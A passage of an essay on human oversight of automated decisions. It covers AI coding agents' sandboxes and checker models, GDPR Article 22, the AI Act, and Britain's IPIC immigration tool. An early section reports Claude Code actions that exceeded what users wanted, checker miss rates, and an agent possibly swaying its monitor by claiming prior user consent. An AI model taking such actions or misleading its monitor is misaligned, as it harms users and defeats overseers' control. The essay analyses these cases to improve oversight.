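Both companies now ask people for approval much less often. OpenAI relies first on limits set in advance. Codex works inside a "sandbox", a restricted area where it can edit certain files but cannot, for example, use the internet. It needs approval only for actions outside the sandbox. In an illustration based on OpenAI's own use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside it. A second model reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. In four of those cases the agent found a safer way to continue, and in the other three it stopped to ask a person. With manual approval, people would have had to answer all 720 requests.

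A second model does not get tired, but it also makes mistakes. When Anthropic tested an early version of its checker on 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted, the checker let 17 percent through. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. In the cases it missed, the checker had usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, someone who writes "clean up old branches" may want the agent to delete old versions of the code from their own computer but not from the copy they share with colleagues.

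A stricter checker would annoy users by interrupting them more often. A fast first filter missed only 6.6 percent of those actions, but it also blocked 8.5 percent of harmless ones. Adding a slower second check cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4 percent but raised the misses to 17 percent. For every 10,000 harmless actions, users would face 40 interruptions instead of 850. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that OpenAI's checker does not guarantee security.

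People can also supervise an agent without approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. The experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring and argues against laws that would require a person to approve every action. The interruptions may also reflect harder tasks, and they don't show how many problems the users missed.

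A third option is to check a sample afterwards, as the Home Office did with its caseworkers' decisions. Sampling takes less work than checking every decision, but it is likely to find rare errors only if the sample is large. If 1 in 100 decisions contains a serious fault, a random sample of 100 has a 63 percent chance of including at least one, and a sample of about 300 has a 95 percent chance. The reviewer must also recognise the fault. An office can learn from a sample that its tool has a problem, but this does not help the people whose cases were not sampled.

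These methods suit programming better than casework. A computer can tell whether a file lies inside a permitted folder, and a programmer can usually test the code and undo a mistake. Limits of this kind don't catch an asylum summary that leaves out a threat from the police. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. A second model could compare the summary with the transcript and point a caseworker to possible omissions, but an office would first need to measure how many omissions the model misses.

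### Whether a model's reasons help

A language model can give reasons for its answer, which a risk score cannot do. If a model's draft ruling cites a section of the law and a page of the transcript, the referee can look up both in a few minutes. This is the best argument for asking a model for reasons, and it holds even if the reasons don't describe how the model reached its answer, because the referee only has to decide whether they are true and support the ruling.

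The argument is weaker if the referee reads the reasons without checking them. A model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, so the explanation can fit the answer without having led to it. Explanations also sometimes increase trust in wrong advice (see the previous section).

Anthropic found a similar effect when one model checked another. The checker was worse at catching unauthorised actions when it could also read the agent's text and tool results. Anthropic suspects that an agent can influence the checker's decision through what it writes, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed, so it shows the checker only the user's messages and the agent's commands. This is evidence that stated reasons can mislead a reviewer, though the reviewer was a model and the test did not measure whether the reasons were sincere. Both companies still recommend monitoring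 an agent's reasoning separately, since it may reveal a problem that the action does not.

A referee who sees only one file cannot tell whether the stated reasons leave out something that affected the result. The agency could check by running the same appeal twice, changing only a detail that should not matter, such as the claimant's name. If the model allows one appeal and rejects the other, and neither draft mentions the name, at least one draft gives incomplete reasons, however well it cites the law.

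## What the law counts as human involvement, and a dispute over a British immigration tool

Nevada's referees must sign a draft ruling before it takes effect. Under many laws, a signature alone does not make a decision a human one, but the laws differ on what else the person must know and do. Whether a decision counts as human can change people's rights. For example, the driver whom Uber had interviewed could not demand the explanation that the other three drivers could.

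### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires the automation, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the organisation must provide safeguards, which normally let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the decision.

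In 2018, European data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of "solely", under which an organisation could avoid Article 22 by paying someone to press "confirm". Their guidelines require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture" (quoted in the campaign group Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office*, a complaint discussed below). The overseer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Writing a system's rules does not count as oversight either, and Italy's data protection authority found that the delivery company Foodinho allocated jobs by solely automated means although its employees had set the algorithm's parameters.

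The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, extended Article 22 in December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, and here a low score almost always led to a refusal. Otherwise nobody would have owed the applicant Article 22's protections, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the bank could not explain the score.

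Suppose a bank receives 100 applications with low scores. If it refuses 98 of them without looking further, the score has effectively determined the outcome. If its staff read the payslips and refuse 60, the score probably has not determined the outcome, though the court set no percentage. A bank whose staff read every payslip and still refuse 98 is harder to judge, because its refusal rate is the same as the first bank's. Someone would need to find out how the staff reached their decisions.

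### What other laws require of the person

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies even when a person makes the final decision. It covers AI systems used in areas the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring, credit, welfare benefits and migration. Developers must build these systems so that an overseer can understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it goes wrong, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. The organisation that uses the system must appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

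These duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the areas listed above, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

California's privacy regulator defines human involvement most precisely. Its rules on automated decision-making apply to businesses that use software to make significant decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. A business is exempt only if a person who knows how to interpret and use the software's output analyses it together with any other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses that already use such software must comply by 1 January 2027.

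The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Since 5 February 2026, organisations have been free to automate most significant decisions if they inform the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

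The new law defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". The version for law enforcement bodies, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), also requires anyone applying this test to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of software to evaluate or predict things about a person. Neither provision specifies what the human has to do, so the test depends heavily on guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator.

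The ICO published draft guidance in March 2026 and still described its guidance as forthcoming in *AdTech 3.0* that November. Under the draft, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the person involved should have real authority, understand the basis of the output and be able to override it. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* adds that the person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect. A review that starts after a driver's account has been closed would therefore come too late.

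| Rule | When it applies | What the person must know | What the person must be able to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions made solely by software | Enough to be competent to change the decision | Consider all relevant data and change the decision |
| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI, even if a person decides | The system's abilities and limits, and how to interpret its output | Disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system |
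| UK law and draft guidance | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | The basis of the output | Change the decision before it takes effect |
| California | Significant decisions by businesses without such a person | How to interpret and use the output | Analyse it with other information and change the decision |

Like the American laws on insurers' doctors, none of these laws sets a minimum time per case. They differ in how much of the rule a person must understand. A Californian recruiter who knows that "red" means an applicant has a high chance of leaving within a year may know enough, even without knowing which answers produced the rating. The AI Act requires more, because a person can hardly recognise a malfunction without some idea of how the system normally behaves.

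All of these laws except the AI Act give organisations a reason to exaggerate the human's part in a decision. The British change has weakened this incentive, because most decisions no longer need human involvement to be lawful. But an organisation can still avoid informing people and hearing their objections by claiming that a person was meaningfully involved. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement such involvement inconsistently.

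### How IPIC recommends immigration cases

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to choose which migrants its staff should consider for enforcement action. It piloted the tool in 2016. Most of what outsiders know about IPIC comes from partly redacted manuals that Privacy International and other groups obtained through freedom of information requests.

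IPIC applies "business rules", which include or exclude people according to facts in their records. It does not use machine learning. The rules are secret, but a hypothetical rule might select everyone whose asylum claim has failed, who has no appeal pending and who holds a valid passport. The rules cover at least six areas of work, including preparing people for removal, tracing people who have lost contact with the authorities, and sharing cases with other agencies, which may then charge someone for hospital care or stop their benefits.

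For removals, the process works roughly as follows:

1. The software searches the records and lists the people it recommends in order of priority. Staff can filter the list, for example by age or nationality.
2. A caseworker opens a recommendation and sees tabs on matters such as the person's documents, family, vulnerability and any barriers to removal. The manual also tells the caseworker to check the department's main databases.
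3. The caseworker accepts the recommendation, rejects it or puts it on hold. Accepting requires no explanation. To reject, the caseworker must choose a reason from a list, and may add a comment.
4. The caseworker has 5 days to change an acceptance and 20 days to change a rejection.
5. Staff enter the action in the main casework system if it is to go ahead.

Privacy International calls the differences in steps 3 and 4 "design nudges" towards acceptance. The manual gives an innocent purpose for the first difference: reasons for rejection help to find faults in the rules or the data. But wrong acceptances can also reveal faults, and the Home Office would find those faults only by checking accepted cases too.

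Rejecting a recommendation takes a caseworker a few seconds, because the reason is chosen from a list. This is less effort than Polish job counsellors needed to change a profile, since they had to type a justification. One option on the caseworkers' list is "reason not listed", and an internal evaluation found that staff chose it disproportionately often. The nudge towards accepting may therefore be fairly weak, unless caseworkers are very short of time or expect a manager to question their rejections. Managers can generate reports on all activity in the tool.

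I think the missing reasons for acceptances are the larger problem, because without them it is hard to check afterwards what a caseworker considered. The tool records the same thing whether a caseworker accepts a recommendation after reading the whole file or after reading nothing. In a statement published by Privacy International, lawyers for affected migrants say that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons, including for people in immigration detention.

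The time limits matter when new information arrives. If a medical report on day 8 shows that a person is too ill to travel, a caseworker who accepted the recommendation can no longer reverse this in IPIC and would have to stop the removal in another system. If the report shows that the person is fit to travel, a caseworker who rejected the recommendation still has 12 days to accept it. The difference may have a practical reason, since accepted cases have to move on to the next team. But it gives staff less time to reverse a mistaken acceptance, which could harm a migrant more than a mistaken rejection.

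### The Home Office's defence

The Home Office says its staff make the decisions. In the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), which ruled on a freedom of information request, the department explains that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for how many they accept or reject. Accepting a recommendation does not start the action, because someone must still enter it in the casework system. The department also says IPIC recommends only which case a caseworker should take up next, not whether to grant an application or bail.

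The ICO accepted in that notice that IPIC "is not an automated decision-making tool" and that it uses no profiling. This helps the Home Office less than it might seem, because the ICO was deciding whether the department could keep parts of its documents secret, not whether the tool complied with data protection law. Privacy International also points out that the department's own impact assessment describes the processing as profiling that could have legal or similarly significant effects.

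Choosing the next case is different from deciding it. Suppose IPIC recommends 1,000 people for possible detention, caseworkers accept 950, and officers detain 200 after a fuller review. The tool almost entirely determined whom the officers considered, but the officers decided whom to detain, and they released or never detained most of the people it selected. Someone with the same history whom the rule left out faced no risk of detention that week.

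The ICO's draft guidance suggests that a choice like this can count as a decision. In an example from *What is ADM?* (2026), a hospital uses software to sort incoming patients by urgency, and the ICO classes this as automated decision-making if no person is meaningfully involved. The ICO also warns that an organisation that misidentifies the decision may look for human involvement at the wrong point. The law firm Wiggin notes in *Automated decision making ICO consults on guidance* that the draft gives "decision" a broad meaning.

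The analogy is imperfect, because a patient the software sends to the back of the queue may be harmed before a doctor steps in, while a caseworker sees each IPIC recommendation before anything happens to the migrant. But the analogy still weakens the argument that a tool cannot make decisions if it only sets priorities.

### Applying the tests to IPIC

IPIC's caseworkers seem to have the required authority, at least on paper, since they can reject any recommendation. They can also look beyond the tool's data, unlike Cigna's doctors, who had no time to open a file. It is less clear that they have the competence the guidelines require. The disclosed manuals tell caseworkers to accept only appropriate recommendations, but not which facts to look for in the databases or how to weigh them. A lawful decision to detain someone involves judging how soon removal is likely, what risk the person poses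 to the public and how vulnerable they are.

Privacy International argues that the review therefore falls short of Article 22. It adds that migrants cannot give their side because nobody tells them about the tool. The Uber drivers did not get to give theirs either, because the company had not interviewed them. The argument is plausible, but the manuals show only how the Home Office designed the review. Caseworkers may have learned elsewhere how to weigh the facts, and some may read every file.

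There is very little evidence of what they do. The internal evaluation mentions an "increased accepted rate" compared with earlier systems, but Privacy International does not give the figure. Either better recommendations or less careful review would raise the rate. The ICO used to treat a high rate as a reason to look further. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), it said that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with a system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its output. Reviewers would find this hard to show from IPIC's records, which give no reasons for accepted recommendations.

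Checking the databases also helps only if they are correct. In November 2026 the ICO reprimanded the Home Office over Helios, a separate system for border watch lists (ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026)). Under the old system, staff could have a dedicated team correct errors in real time. When Helios replaced it in October 2024, the department had no proper procedure for reporting errors. It also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it almost impossible to identify the record that needed correcting. An IPIC caseworker who carefully checked a recommendation against a wrong record could still accept a bad recommendation.

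The AI Act and the Californian rules do not apply to the Home Office. Even in the EU, IPIC might fall outside the AI Act, because the Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. A simpler tool can therefore be exempt from the most detailed oversight requirements, although a wrongful detention does the same harm whether the rule came from machine learning or an official.

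Privacy International's complaint also covers a second tool, which recommended how long people on immigration bail should wear a GPS ankle tag, and the argument from SCHUFA seems stronger there. A caseworker entered data, and the tool produced a "harm score" that set the minimum time before the person could exchange the tag for a handheld tracker. The caseworker could not shorten this period, even if the score seemed too high. The tool also could not recommend ending the tracking. The Home Office used it for every regular review for about three months in 2023, and those reviews ended the tracking in only 0.9 percent of cases. Tracking may have been justified in many of the others, but a caseworker who wanted to end it would have had to reach a result that the form did not offer, as in Australia.

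The Home Office says it stopped using this second tool in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that it saved effort. Privacy International cites a letter from May 2024 that still refers to an automated recommendation.

### Where the complaint stands

Privacy International filed its complaint with the ICO on 18 August 2025. It wants the regulator to order the Home Office to stop processing personal data with the two tools, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*. The article reports that the ICO is investigating but does not quote the regulator. The ICO does not appear to have published a decision since.

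The delay may have little to do with the merits, because in June 2026 critics accused the ICO of ignoring thousands of data protection complaints and threatened it with legal action (Computer Weekly, *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints*, 2026). *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), written for the Open Rights Group, another campaign organisation, still listed IPIC among the AI tools that the immigration system was testing or using in October 2026.

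The 2025 Act does not apply retroactively, so the old Article 22 governs what the Home Office did before February 2026 and the new rules govern what it has done since. The new rules may not help the department much, because IPIC uses markers of illness and vulnerability, which could still bring it under the stricter limits on sensitive data. The Court of Justice decided SCHUFA after Brexit, so the ruling does not bind British courts or the ICO, but they may take it into account.

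Migrants might not learn much about the rules even after a finding against the Home Office. British data protection law has an exemption for immigration control, and the department argues that people who knew how it prioritises cases could avoid enforcement. Privacy International accepts that the exemption could apply, but says the department cannot use it to withhold everything.

### Green's case against oversight rules

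Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, would object to the whole approach. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and policy documents that call for such oversight. Like Article 22, twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by software. Others stress that the official must keep the final say, and the strictest require the human's contribution to be meaningful.

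Green argues that all three kinds require something people cannot reliably do, because most research finds that people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Policymakers rarely cite evidence that oversight works, and when they mention research, they usually do so to warn that people rely on algorithms too much.

Green draws a second criticism from this, that oversight rules can make matters worse. An agency that wants to use a doubtful tool can point to the official who checks its output, and so avoid the question of whether it should use the tool at all. The Home Office's impact assessment for IPIC fits this description fairly well. According to Privacy International, the only safeguards the assessment mentions against wrong recommendations are staff review and continuing tests of the tool, and it does not discuss how good the review is.

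Green does not want to remove the official or ban algorithms. The proposal is to replace blanket oversight rules with "institutional oversight" in two stages:

1. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency must justify it in writing. It must show that the algorithm suits the decision and improves on what officials do without it, and it must provide evidence that the planned form of human oversight works.
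2. The agency must publish this justification and may use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

For IPIC, the evidence could come from planted test cases, such as people whose pending asylum claim appears only in the main database. If caseworkers accepted the tool's recommendations in most of these cases, the Home Office could no longer rely on caseworkers as the safeguard. It could publish the results without revealing the tool's rules, which would meet part of its objection to disclosure.

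### Who gets the blame

Green also warns that oversight rules let agencies and software companies shift responsibility to junior staff. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, protecting the technology's reputation, even though the operator had limited control over what happened.

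One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped, but a light on the control panel suggested the valve had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators, who had misunderstood the state of the reactor partly because the panel was misleading.

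An IPIC caseworker could end up in a similar position. In its reply to Privacy International's request for information, the Home Office said "the final decision always rests with the caseworker". If someone with a serious mental illness is detained because the tool's vulnerability tab was empty, the file will show that the caseworker accepted the recommendation, but not how many other cases the caseworker had that day or whether anyone had explained what an empty tab meant.

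Data protection law gives employees some protection, because the organisation, not the employee, has to answer to the regulator. The insurers' doctors were in a similar position, since the patients sued the companies. Elish's concept is therefore more useful for explaining internal discipline and public blame than for predicting who will lose in court. Accepting it also does not mean excusing every operator, since a caseworker who had an hour, a correct file and the power to say no may simply have made a bad decision.

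### Replies to Green

The evidence is less one-sided than Green's conclusion suggests. The workers in Allegheny County often corrected for wrong scores, and in the experiments people generally did better with a system than without one. Whether human review of a tool helps depends on what it is compared with. An agency that now relies on unaided officials may gain from a tool even if the officials rarely catch its errors, while an agency that could run the tool alone may gain little from adding an official. Green's first stage allows for this because it calls for evidence about the specific tool and kind of review.

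Requiring proof before adoption is difficult in practice because some of the best evidence comes from tools already in use. The Colorado trial of the child protection score could measure injuries to children only because the county let some teams use the score on real cases. A workable version of Green's rule would therefore have to allow limited trials. It would also have to define how much proof is enough, since even the Colorado results were not conclusive.

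One could also object that Green demands more of algorithms than of people. The Boston housing authority never had to prove that its employees' discretion was fair before they used it to keep projects segregated. If new tools must pass a test that was never applied to existing practice, a bad practice may survive because its replacement is only somewhat better. This is a reason to test the old practice alongside the new one, as the better trials do, rather than to skip the test.

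Public approval seems the weaker of Green's two stages, particularly for a tool like IPIC. Most of the people it selects cannot vote, and many voters may welcome a tool that leads to more removals, even if some are mistaken. Green says that governments should not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, so approval alone would not be enough. But someone independent of both the agency and the majority would have to apply that condition.

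The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, agrees with much of Green's diagnosis but would keep human oversight and improve it. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) says that adding a person does not by itself improve outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability. It calls oversight "meaningful" if the person's active involvement improves the system's decisions, and "effective" if it has a tangible benefit, such as preventing harm or making outcomes fairer.

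Several conditions follow from the mistakes that the EDPS thinks organisations make:

- Overseers need enough time to react and an interface that makes it easy to step in.
- They need real authority, and must not hold back for fear of what happens if the system later turns out to be right.
- The system should recognise cases it cannot handle and pass them to a person. A benefits system could do this when someone's records contradict the income they declared.
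- It should show how confident it is and give a clear rationale for its output.

The EDPS uses England's 2020 exam grades as an example of a lack of authority. The regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40 percent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

The conditions on time and authority address problems that appeared repeatedly in Poland and at Cigna. The case for confidence scores and rationales is weaker, since neither explanations nor confidence displays made a significant difference in the experiments. Handing difficult cases to a person works only if the system can identify them. The Australian software could not have flagged the missing choice about cancelling payments, because its designers had never programmed that choice into it.

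The EDPS's definitions also differ from the legal tests because they count oversight as effective only if it improves decisions. A reviewer could meet all three Californian conditions and still improve nothing, like the recruiters who had a good tool and full authority but did worse than the tool alone. But the EDPS's standard is hard to apply in a single case, because a detained migrant cannot show from one file whether caseworkers improve IPIC's recommendations on average. That person needs a rule about what the caseworker had to read and consider. Checking the average is a job for the agency and its regulator, who can require a trial.

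The EDPS suggests presuming that a system is automated if its operators rely heavily on its recommendations. The organisation would then have to treat the system as if it were acting alone and build in effective oversight. Applying this presumption to IPIC would reverse the present position, in which the Home Office can point to the caseworker and Privacy International has to show from redacted manuals that the caseworker's review is inadequate. The Home Office already holds the acceptance rates and could measure how long caseworkers spend on each recommendation, so it is much better placed than Privacy International to show whether the review is adequate.
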